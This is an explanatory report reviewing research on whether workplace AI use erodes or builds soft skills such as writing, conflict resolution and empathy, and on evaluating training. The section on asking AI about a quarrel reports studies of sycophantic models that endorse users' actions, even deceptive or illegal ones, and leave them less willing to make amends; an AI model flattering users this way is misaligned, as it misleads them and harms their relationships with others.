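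The remaining experiment, with 2,997 people, compared the AI tool with 49 professional editors who averaged 25 years of experience. The editors rewrote participants' practice letters and commented on them. People who had practised with AI later scored 0.20 standard deviations higher than those who had worked with an editor's feedback, but human readers were equally willing to interview both groups. The tool may just have been better at teaching the qualities that earned high marks.

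Those principles are to be brief, make the text easy to read and navigate, use formatting sparingly, and make it easy to respond. Following them would improve most business emails but wouldn't help the account manager judge whether a furious client wants an apology or an explanation, so the experiments test clear writing more than tact.

They also tested people after a single session with AI, and Lira and colleagues say that repeated use might bring smaller gains or even do harm. Riva and colleagues describe a three-month field experiment with 133 patent lawyers, which comes closer to ordinary work. AI improved junior lawyers' drafting more than senior lawyers'. But on a later task without AI, the seniors had most of the benefit from having used it, and juniors who had used it did no better on average than juniors who had not. Perhaps senior lawyers can see why the AI's draft is better than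 their own and remember the reason, while juniors see only that it is better. The juniors did not get worse, but anyone judging them by their AI-assisted drafts would have greatly overestimated how much they had learned.

### What writers and recruiters report

Surveys and interviews cover much longer periods of AI use than these experiments, but they depend on people noticing changes in their own skills. In the study by Lira and colleagues, participants who had practised with AI wrote better letters than those who had practised alone, but they did not think they had learned more and rated their own writing about the same. If people can miss an improvement from minutes earlier, they can probably also miss a slow decline in their skills.

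Varanasi, Nov and Wiesenfeld (2026) point out in *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* that professionals may not know how far their skills have decayed, so they asked 403 people who write for a living what they do to keep their skills up. Keeping up a skill here means continuing to practise it after mastering it.

The answers varied with how the writers regarded AI. Those who saw it as a rival did more to maintain their skills. They also put more effort into their relationships at work. The threat from AI seems to have led them to seek out other people, which matters for soft skills. Writers who saw AI as a collaborator were more productive and more satisfied, but reported habits that tend to let skills decline. Writers who held both views strongly were highly productive and did a lot to maintain their skills, but enjoyed their work less than those who saw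 AI only as a collaborator.

The survey doesn't show that an employer could protect writers' skills by making them feel threatened. Each respondent answered only once, so the results can't show whether the feeling of threat or the practice came first. Pride in the craft might lead a writer both to practise every day and to resent AI. The survey also measured writers' efforts to maintain their skills rather than the skills themselves, and a writer who has stopped practising may still write as well as ever for years.

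Recruiters depend on soft skills more directly than most writers do, and many work in the departments that General Assembly's respondents run. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025. The recruiters insisted that they made the final decisions, but AI often wrote the job requirements and the criteria for scoring interviews, and summarised what candidates had said. Surati and colleagues conclude that recruiters, especially junior ones, are losing skills, although a few had gained some by using AI.

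The losses described in the interviews are mainly in knowledge of the field and in deciding when to rely on AI, which are closer to thinking skills than to soft skills. A recruiter who lets AI prepare her questions and take her notes still has to put a nervous candidate at ease, and she might do it better if she isn't typing. But a recruiter who expects a summary has less reason to listen closely, and listening is a soft skill. The interviews don't show which effect is larger, because nobody tested how well the recruiters interview without AI. The researchers also phrased their question about deskilling to make recruiters comfortable admitting it, which may have brought out honest answers but may also have encouraged some people to agree.

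### Customer service with the AI switched off

The best workplace evidence comes from periods when an AI assistant crashed. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered questions from American small businesses by chat. About 1,600 of them got the assistant, which suggested replies during chats. They could use, change or ignore each suggestion.

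The assistant had learned from the chats of the company's best agents, and its developers trained it to favour empathetic replies, so it passed on ways of dealing with people as well as technical answers. Agents who got it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and the least skilled fifth resolved 36% more. Their English became more fluent, and the weaker agents' wording grew more like that of the strongest. All of this happened while the assistant was running, so the better English and tact may have come from the assistant rather than from the agents' own skills.

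The system sometimes failed for a few minutes to a few hours, as on 10 September 2020, when an engineer accidentally crashed it while testing how much traffic it could handle. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during these outages, agents' chats were still 15% to 25% shorter than before they got the tool, a saving of six to eleven minutes on a typical 43-minute chat. If the agents had merely been relying on the assistant, they should have returned to their old speed, or fallen below it if their own skills had eroded.

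The saving was only 10% to 15% when the assistant was working, but that doesn't mean agents did better without it. Outages were rare, the estimates are imprecise, and customers who wrote in during an outage may have had simpler problems. The pattern over time is more informative. Agents were hardly faster than before if the assistant failed a month after they got it, but clearly faster if they had used it for three months, as one would expect if they had been learning.

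Agents who had followed the suggestions most closely in their first month gained the most during outages, while those who had mostly ignored them gained nothing. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think that agents learned by trying out a suggestion and seeing how the customer reacted. For example, an agent might recap the problem halfway through a chat only because the assistant suggested it, notice that the customer relaxed, and do it again when the assistant was down.

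This result counts against the view that people learn nothing from words they did not write. But the agents handed over only part of the job, so they kept practicing while also seeing examples. They followed only 38% of the suggestions on average, and in 30% to 40% of chats the assistant made none.

The outage results also cover only the length of chats. The company did not record whether the agent solved the problem in each chat, and an agent can shorten a chat by being curt. The results don't show how agents cope with angry customers without the assistant. Customers were politer to agents who had the assistant and asked for a manager less often, which makes the job more pleasant but gives agents less practice with angry people.

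The data come from an early assistant, which the company introduced mainly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021, about two years before ChatGPT appeared. It typically suggested a friendly sentence or a link to a help page. Assistants can now write the entire reply and handle many chats without a human agent. New customer service agents may write much less of each conversation than the agents in the study did, so they may learn less from working with an assistant.

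*Generative AI in Action*, a field experiment at Alibaba, is more recent and better designed in one respect, because the company assigned the assistant at random. But none of its main results comes from agents who had the assistant and then lost it, as agents did in the outages, so those results cannot show whether anyone's unaided skill changed.

They come closest in the later part of each chat. The assistant drafts a diagnosis and a proposed solution at the start, and the agent then has to resolve the issue with the customer alone. Agents with access to the assistant also replied faster in these later stages and did more of the talking. That could reflect confidence or skill, but they also had an easier task than the other agents because the AI had already supplied a diagnosis and a solution.

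Customers gave higher ratings to agents who had the assistant, although they were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. Among the best fifth of agents, however, ratings fell and more customers came back. The researchers attributed this to slower replies. Agents at Alibaba handle several chats at once, and top performers who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer and took longer to answer. They also relied on its suggestions less than other agents did, so it is unlikely that they had stopped thinking for themselves. A manager who saw only the worse results might well report that AI was degrading her best people's communication skills. The quality of work done with AI is therefore poor evidence of whether workers have gained or lost skill.

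### Asking AI about a quarrel

Of the skills in General Assembly's 52% question, conflict resolution has the most direct evidence of harm, and researchers have studied sycophancy as the cause. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 leading models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including when those actions involved deception or breaking the law.

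Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how this affects users. Some participants got responses from a sycophantic AI and others from an AI that was less eager to agree. The 2025 version of the paper gives the size of the effect for two of the experiments. When the quarrel was hypothetical, people who got the sycophantic responses were 28% less willing to repair the relationship. When they chatted live with the AI about a real conflict of their own, they were 10% less willing. People who had talked to the sycophantic AI were also more convinced that they were right.

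The live experiment is closer to what happens at work, so its smaller figure is the better guide. If people in the comparison group rated their willingness to make amends at 5 on a seven-point scale (an invented score), a 10% fall would take it to 4.5. That change would be barely noticeable in one person, but across a large company where people regularly ask a chatbot who was right, it could mean many fewer apologies.

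Even so, one conversation cannot show a lasting loss of skill. Participants said how willing they were to make peace right after talking to the AI, when its praise was fresh in their minds. A designer who has just heard that her coworker behaved outrageously may feel less like apologising that afternoon and change her mind by the morning. Willingness also differs from ability, since she may know how to apologise and choose not to. Only a later test without AI could show that she had lost the skill.

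These comparisons also included only people who talked to an AI. They show that an AI that flatters its users does more harm than one that doesn't, but they don't show whether either is worse than complaining to a friend at work. Friends also take sides, so the designer could be better off with a chatbot that asks what her coworker would say than with a friend who has disliked the coworker for years.

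The effect could still weaken people's skills over time, because participants trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. No experiment has yet tested whether people who keep using it, and so attempt fewer reconciliations, get worse at reconciling.

Agreeable AI doesn't always harden people's opinions. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment in which 1,500 people made economic decisions with a measurably sycophantic model. The model still brought people who had started out on opposite sides closer together, though making it more sycophantic weakened this effect. Economic decisions are less personal than quarrels, so people may find it easier to change their minds about them.

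### Passive and active use

Clearer evidence of loss comes from technical work, where people are easier to test. In a 2026 trial by Shen and Tamkin, 52 software developers learned to use a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Some of them, chosen at random, could use AI while they worked. Riva and colleagues report that on a quiz about what they had learned, those who had used AI scored about 50% on average, and those who had not scored 67%.

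The developers almost certainly learned less with AI, but because the study had only 52 people, the true difference could be anywhere from modest to very large. The measured gap is 0.74 standard deviations, and if the two groups were equally large, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 1.3.

Developers who asked the AI to explain things, or asked it how the library worked, tended to learn more than those who just let it produce the code. But the developers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked questions may have been more curious people who would have done well on the quiz anyway.

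Other experiments suggest that how people use AI also matters. The researchers who gave high-school students an unrestricted tutor also gave some students a version that offered hints instead of solutions, which largely prevented the fall in exam scores. In another study in the review, students who used ordinary AI tools scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test without AI, and still had an advantage a week later. The lasting gains were larger for students who had asked AI to explain ideas than for those who had it write for them.

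Using AI passively is tempting because it takes little effort. In an experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 191 people worked on fraction problems with an AI that would give a full solution to anyone who typed "answer?", while 163 others had no help. After the AI was removed, those who had used it did worse on their own and gave up sooner. Riva and colleagues add that across all such experiments in the series, with 1,222 people, the drop was largest among those who had sought answers rather than hints. They also note that people who lose help in the middle of a task may do badly because they are annoyed or need a moment to adjust, even if they have lost no skill. That explanation fits the high-school students' exam results less well.

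Wu and colleagues made AI help with logic puzzles cheaper for some people than for others, and those with cheaper help asked for it more often. People who asked for help did worse once it was gone, though they may have been weaker at puzzles to begin with. Employees can ask an assistant built into an email program for help for free. Easy help may also make people practise less overall. Researchers observed this among students who could use AI at any time, according to an article in INSEAD Knowledge.

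### How far this carries over to soft skills

There is good reason to expect something similar when people communicate. The account manager who sends the AI's draft skips guessing how her client will take it, much as a developer who asks for finished code skips working out how the library behaves.

But the comparison is limited because the developers were learning something entirely new, so they had no earlier knowledge of it to rely on. People start their first job with soft skills they learned elsewhere in life, much as Hovd says soldiers arrive with moral skills.

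A good letter also shows more of how it was written than the solution to a mathematics problem, which often doesn't reveal how anyone reached it. Lira and colleagues suggest that this is why their participants could learn from one AI example. The account manager can see that the AI put the apology first and kept it to one sentence, but the letter doesn't show her how to tell that this client wanted an apology, which is usually the harder part with a difficult client.

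Finally, workers get feedback from the people they communicate with. A support agent who pastes in a sympathetic sentence sees how a real customer responds to it, whereas a developer who pastes in working code learns only that it works. This may be why agents who followed suggestions closely did well during outages, even though copying looks like the passive use that harmed learning elsewhere. The account manager also gets feedback from her clients, but it comes more slowly, and she can learn from it only if she remembers what the AI wrote for her.

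All this suggests that passive use harms written communication less than programming, and likely affects face-to-face conversation even less. Nobody has run a trial like Shen and Tamkin's for soft skills.

Most of these experiments also concern people who were learning, so they provide little evidence on whether experienced workers lose skills they already have. The most worrying evidence of that comes from medicine. Riva and colleagues studied doctors in several hospitals who began using an AI system that points out possible growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a type of growth, fell from 28.4% before the system was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. This was not an experiment, so something else may have caused the fall, and the system was not generative AI. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from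 calming a client. But these doctors were experienced, so long experience may not fully protect people from losing a skill.

### Which uses lead to loss and which to learning

Skill loss is most clearly linked to asking AI for a finished answer and accepting it without working on the problem. The good evidence for this comes from mathematics and programming. Researchers have tested people working without AI in two kinds of communication, cover letters and support chats, and AI users did better in both. The junior patent lawyers neither gained nor lost on average. So no experiment yet directly supports the claim that AI help generally weakens people's communication skills. The claim remains plausible for people who send AI's drafts unread, because none of these tests covered people who had done that for months.

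Asking AI to judge a quarrel carries a different risk. The evidence links it to people being less willing to make peace, at least when the AI flatters them, but so far not to their being less able to do so.

People learned when they used AI's words as an example and then wrote their own, tried a suggestion on a real person and watched what happened, or asked for an explanation or a hint. The account manager could do all of this with the assistant she already has. She could write her own reply to the client first, compare it with the AI's, and send whichever parts of each she thinks will work. This would take perhaps ten minutes instead of one.

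An account manager's boss would probably not notice whether she uses AI to replace practice or to support it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and argues that both uses can produce the same work, though only programmers who use AI to support practice are improving. Contests that forbid AI appear to reveal the difference. An advertising agency has no such contest, so it may not find out how its account manager has been using AI until she meets a client in person.

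## Whether training, including practice with AI, can protect soft skills

Employers can train people before that meeting. But much of the training that large companies plan is about AI itself, and 64% of the leaders in General Assembly's survey are under pressure to deliver it. Lagonsin reports that 57% expect demand to grow for job-specific AI training, and 59% expect it to grow for soft skills training.

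Of the leaders surveyed, 55% expect more hands-on training and 56% expect more personalised courses. Ready-made courses from outside suppliers are the most likely to decline, although only 15% of organisations expect to rely on them less.

People learn soft skills by practising them, so whether hands-on training helps depends on what they practise. If the junior account manager spends an afternoon getting the assistant to write better apologies, she gets better at instructing the assistant but not at apologising. The survey figures don't show how many courses include the practice in judgment and collaboration that Grassi describes.

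*Learning and Development Leaders Are Using AI to Rebuild Their Function* (2026) announced a study in which RedThread Research, a research and advisory firm, interviewed learning leaders. Tilo reports that one of them, a global head of learning, found that leaders across her company were already building their own courses with AI. She concluded that guidelines alone would not make these courses good, so her team is building an AI agent that designs training for people outside the department. The agent has to define what a course should achieve and how to measure it.

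That could help, because a sales director can now produce a course on difficult conversations in an afternoon without having learners practice any. But the study describes what learning leaders are trying to do and doesn't test whether employees kept any skill as a result.

### Rules about when to use AI

Some companies have changed the work itself instead of adding courses. In its article on de-skilling, BCG gives several examples, three of which show how much the remedies can vary.

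| Organisation | What it does | Evidence of effect that BCG offers |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | Junior staff frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a baseline analysis before they may use AI to refine it | Early results: better questions, clearer reasons for decisions, faster progress towards independent work. No figures |
| A leading Indian bank | All business and support functions hold an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month | None |
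| CNIL, France's data protection authority | Managers assess how well employees challenge AI output | More accountability, and critical thinking sustained. No figures |

Shell's rule has the most support from other research, since the clearest losses in experiments came when people took a finished answer from AI without working on the problem. But junior staff usually ask better questions after some months in a job, whatever the rules are. Shell also introduced peer review and checkpoints at which employees must challenge the AI's assumptions, so even a real improvement could have come from those measures instead of the rule.

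If the account manager followed the same rule with emails, she would also have to compare her draft with the AI's, since people in the cover-letter experiments learned little from practising alone.

The bank's sessions include case discussions, sector briefings and team retrospectives, in which colleagues discuss how their work has gone. Of the three remedies, this one gives people the most practice at dealing with each other. However, the sessions take place on only twelve days a year, and employees can go back to using the chatbot afterwards.

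CNIL's assessment concerns a thinking skill, since challenging a chatbot requires no tact. A version for soft skills would assess how an employee tells a colleague that his AI-written report is wrong. Employers should introduce such assessments carefully, because leaders at the software company Salesforce found that introducing new evaluation criteria together with new technology made employees anxious and distorted their performance.

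Most of BCG's examples protect analysis and judgment, the skills its article considers most at risk. Such rules leave much AI use untouched. An employee could follow Shell's rule fully and still have AI write every awkward message to a colleague. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) analysed about 105,000 conversations with its Copilot assistant from one week in February and classed 19% of the activity as working with people.

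Some workers say they intentionally do some work without AI to keep their skills sharp. In a Microsoft survey of 20,000 AI-using knowledge workers in ten countries, 43% of "Frontier Professionals" said they do this, compared with 30% of the others. Microsoft put 16% of respondents in that group, which it defined as people who use AI agents for complex work and routinely rethink how they do their jobs.

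The gap suggests that heavy use of AI and deliberate practice can go together. It doesn't show that using AI more makes people more careful. Microsoft picked out the advanced group partly by habits such as setting shared standards for AI work, and people with those habits are probably deliberate about their skills too. The overall share is

0.16 × 43 + 0.84 × 30 ≈ 32%,

so about two-thirds of AI users don't report the habit at all. Those who do may be protecting their spreadsheets rather than their soft skills, because the published result doesn't distinguish between the two. Nor did Microsoft, which sells AI assistants, test whether their skills stayed sharp.

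### How AI role-play works

Working without AI preserves the practice people already get. Role-play with an AI partner and mentor, of the kind Ziems and colleagues propose, is meant to give them more.

*Rehearsal* (Shaikh, Chai and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind for practising conflict, built on GPT-4. Users choose from prepared disputes or describe one of their own. The system relies on a theory of conflict that sorts what people say by strategy. Someone can threaten the other person ("power"), appeal to rules or fairness ("rights"), or talk about what each side wants and why ("interests"). The theory's advice is to stay with interests where possible and make concrete proposals, because threats tend to provoke more threats.

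Suppose the account manager practises with a client who opens by threatening to complain to her boss. If she tells him to watch his tone, the system shows her other replies she could have sent, with a score for how likely each is to calm things down. She can try one and see how he reacts. Before writing each of his replies, the software chooses a strategy for the client and estimates how close the dispute is to a resolution.

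The system includes these extra steps because an ordinary chatbot makes a poor opponent. Two trained evaluators compared replies from the full system with replies from simpler versions, without knowing which was which. Plain GPT-4 gave in too quickly and offered solutions even when the user had proposed nothing. A version that had the score but not the strategies hardly ever softened, however well the user behaved. The full system did best overall, but in the first three messages its replies ranked about the same as plain GPT-4's. So a training manager who tested a role-play tool for two minutes could easily miss these faults.

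Models have improved greatly since then, but Cheng and colleagues found that leading ones still agree with users too readily. To practice, the account manager needs a simulated client who stays angry until she gives him a reason to calm down.

### What the trials found

The important question about role-play is whether the skills people practise transfer to real situations, since someone may learn to satisfy a simulated client and still offend a real one. Shaikh and colleagues tested Rehearsal in a controlled trial, and three more recent trials cover related skills. Kumar and colleagues taught people to comfort someone in trouble. Haut, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Standardized Patient Improves Human Conversations in Advanced Cancer Care*, trained healthcare students and staff to discuss incurable illness. *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) studied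 beginner counsellors.

| Trial | Participants | Main result | Tested with real people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaikh and colleagues | 40 adults | About two-thirds fewer threats and twice as many cooperative moves as people who had only a video and notes | Yes, with a researcher playing the opponent by text |
| Haut and colleagues | 51 healthcare students and staff | Marks out of 1 rose by 0.15, against 0.06 for people who read study materials | Yes, with actors playing patients |
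| Kumar and colleagues | 968 adults | Empathy scores rose by 0.98 standard deviations more than without feedback | No, only with AI partners |
| *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* | Over 90 novice counsellors | With AI feedback, questions improved by 6.6%. Without it, empathy worsened by 9.6% | No test with real clients reported |

In the Rehearsal trial, everyone watched a four-minute video and received a list of strategies. Half then practised with the system. The training took at most 25 minutes in total. Each participant then had a dispute with a researcher in a new scenario and sent ten messages without help. People who had only the video and notes used threats or coercion in an average of 2.9 messages, compared with 1.0 for those who had practised. Appeals to interests averaged 1.5 in the group that had not practised and 3.0 in the group that had.

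The two groups did about equally well on a quiz about the strategies, but the group that had only studied the theory used them less. This supports the view that people learn soft skills by practising them. One participant without the role-play said the strategies were easy to read about and much harder to stick to.

The final opponent was a human researcher following a script that suited the training. The researcher opened with a hostile move, retaliated against hostility, and yielded after repeated cooperation. A real client may stay furious even if the account manager asks skilfully about the client's interests. Participants also had nothing at stake. The comparison group had no practice of any kind, so twenty-five minutes of role-play with a colleague might have worked just as well.

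The study by Haut and colleagues came closer to real conversation because participants spoke aloud. Each participant first talked to an actor playing a cancer patient. One group then practised with SOPHIE, an animated patient who has advanced lung cancer and doesn't know it is incurable, and received automated feedback. The other group read about the same skills. Everyone then talked to an actor again. Five people scored each conversation, and four of them did not know which group the participant was in or whether it was the first or second conversation.

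The SOPHIE group improved more, but it also started lower. Its average mark went from 0.52 to 0.67, while the reading group's went from 0.59 to 0.65. How much credit the training deserves depends on the gap of 0.07 at the start. If that gap reflected a lasting difference in skill, the effect is the difference between the two rises:

0.15 − 0.06 = 0.09.

If the SOPHIE group simply had a bad first conversation, its marks would have recovered without the training, and the training's effect is only the final gap of 0.02. The true effect is probably somewhere between that gap and the difference in the two groups' gains. Haut and colleagues checked one of the three skills, empowering the patient, in a smaller set of participants who had started with similar marks. The SOPHIE group still gained twice as much, 0.16 against 0.08, which suggests that the training had an effect.

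The study did not measure how long the improvement lasted. Participants rated the feedback 4.7 out of 5 but the simulated patient's realism only 3.4, and some found her "creepy". When told she was dying, she would say things like "Thank you for allowing me to express my emotions", which few people would say in that situation.

Kumar and colleagues ran a much larger trial but did not test transfer. Participants had three four-minute text conversations with simulated people who had, for example, lost a job or missed a promotion. Between conversations, some got feedback from an AI coach, some watched two videos of a human expert, some got both, and some got neither. Although the videos lasted only 92 seconds in total, they raised scores by 0.55 standard deviations, more than half the coach's effect, and reduced unsolicited advice as much as the coach did. Much of what people needed to learn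 was apparently the simple rule of not telling an upset colleague what to do.

The coach did more than the videos to get people to ask questions and show that they had understood. People rarely copied the coach's wording, and only 1.3% of coached conversations contained a complete phrase it had recommended. But an AI model that applied the same principles as the coach gave the marks, a weakness the cover-letter experiments share.

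To check the AI's scores, the researchers asked 150 people to choose the more empathic of two conversations. They picked the one the AI had scored higher 51% of the time when the gap was one point and 73% when it was five. The coach raised scores by 2.9 points. Kumar and colleagues say that an observer would prefer the coached version about two-thirds of the time, but judging by their figures, it would probably be nearer 60%. That is a useful gain from one short session, though much less striking than 0.98 standard deviations sounds.

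Everyone in the counselling trial practised with AI, but only some got feedback. Those who did asked better questions and got better at reflecting back what a client had said. Those who practised without feedback gave less inappropriate advice, but their empathy got worse. Perhaps people stop trying to be kind when they are talking to software and nobody points it out.

A later study of SOPHIE, *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), fits that explanation. Nearly half of participants found it hard to feel real empathy with an AI patient, although 71% thought their communication had improved overall.

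Feedback therefore seems essential, but busy employees are likely to skip it. If the account manager only asks a general chatbot to play her client for ten minutes before a meeting, she is practising without feedback, which made the counsellors less empathic. She would do better to ask it afterwards what she got wrong, provided its answer isn't just flattery.

All four trials were short, and none followed people back to their jobs. They show that AI can teach some soft skills, at least for the length of an experiment, but not that an hour of role-play makes up for a year of having an assistant write your difficult emails.

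### Does soft skills training pay?

Better evidence of lasting effects comes from a trial that did not involve AI. In *Returns to On-the-Job Soft Skills Training*, Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham (2023) studied women working in Indian garment factories. The employer offered some of them, chosen at random, a soft skills course that ran for months. The course made the women more outgoing and better at communicating, and they later learned more technical skills. After it ended, they were 13.5% more productive than the workers who had not taken it.

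The trained workers' wages rose by only about 0.5%, and they were no more likely to leave than other workers, so the company kept most of the benefit. Eight months after the course ended, the company had recovered its costs and earned another $258 for every $100 it spent, a net return of 258%.

This result counters a common objection to soft skills training, that a company pays for the course and then loses the employee or sees no difference in her work. It is weaker evidence about practice with a simulated client, because the course took far longer than half an hour and the women took it while working alongside colleagues with whom they could use what they learned. A factory can also count what its workers sew, whereas an advertising agency would struggle to measure how much it earned because an employee handled a quarrel well.

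The trial also doesn't show that training protects skills from AI. The women were learning skills that many of them had had little chance to develop, and chatbots weren't handling their conversations for them. An office worker whose AI assistant writes her messages may have far fewer chances to use what a course taught her, in which case the benefit could fade sooner.

### Measuring whether training worked

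Many companies would not notice such fading. In General Assembly's survey, 47% of leaders count business outcomes such as revenue or profit among their top measures of success, and 36% count course completions. Neither measures soft skills, because people can finish a course without learning the skill, and an agency's profits depend on much besides how its staff talk to clients.

Like the 26% of leaders who struggle to tell competence from mere completion of an AI course, respondents to two other surveys report trouble measuring skills or the effects of training. *HR leaders pressed to prove learning's impact, but data falls short* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey by the learning-technology company Go1 in which 38% said that relying too much on completion figures makes it hard to connect training with business results. In *The AI assessment gap*, a survey of 207 leaders by Talogy, which sells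 assessments, 78% said their organisations struggle to assess AI-related skills. Companies that can't yet tell whether people have learned to use an AI tool are unlikely to know whether using it has made them less tactful.

Trainees' ratings of their own skills are easy to collect but unreliable. In the trial by Kumar and colleagues, 87% of participants believed they had clearly shown understanding, while the AI marker rated only 9% as having done so effectively. Participants who rated themselves highly did no better than the rest. Employees' answers about whether a course improved their communication will mostly reflect whether they enjoyed it.

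A company could instead test unaided skill before and after the course. Suppose the agency has 60 account managers to train and wants to know whether a course on difficult clients works. It can use the same kind of test as in a trial of the AI assistant, changing only the grouping and the timing. Each manager would answer an email without AI and spend ten minutes with an actor, and judges who don't know who is in which group would rate the results.

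1. After the first test, the agency ranks the managers by their marks and pairs neighbours in the ranking. It draws lots within each pair to decide who takes the course now and who takes it in three months. The two groups then start almost level, which avoids the difficulty with the SOPHIE result.
2. Everyone takes the test again a week after the first course ends, and once more three months later, just before the second group starts. The agency prepares three cases of each kind and varies their order, so that an easy case can't pass for an improvement.

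Say that both groups begin at 62 out of 100, and that a week after the course the trained group scores 73 and the other 64 (the marks are invented). The course is then worth nine marks. If marks vary with a standard deviation of 15 and people's first and second marks have a correlation of 0.6, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting such an effect is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15² × (1 − 0.6²) / 9² ≈ 28.

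Sixty managers are therefore enough, though not to confirm a smaller benefit later. If the difference had shrunk to five marks after three months, the agency would need about 90 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting it. A smaller company could pool its results with others that use the same course.

The test won't show whether managers use the skill in their ordinary work, so someone has to observe that work too. A training specialist at a financial firm told Go1 that their team observes employees on the job during and after training. The agency could have a supervisor sit in on a few client calls and ask which emails the managers wrote themselves.

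A higher mark after a course also doesn't show that the course protects skills from decline. If everyone kept using the AI assistant and both groups then lost four marks a year, the trained managers would still be ahead, but the course would not have slowed the loss, and their nine-mark gain would be gone in a little over two years. To find out whether training protects soft skills, the agency would have to leave one group untrained for longer than three months and keep testing both.
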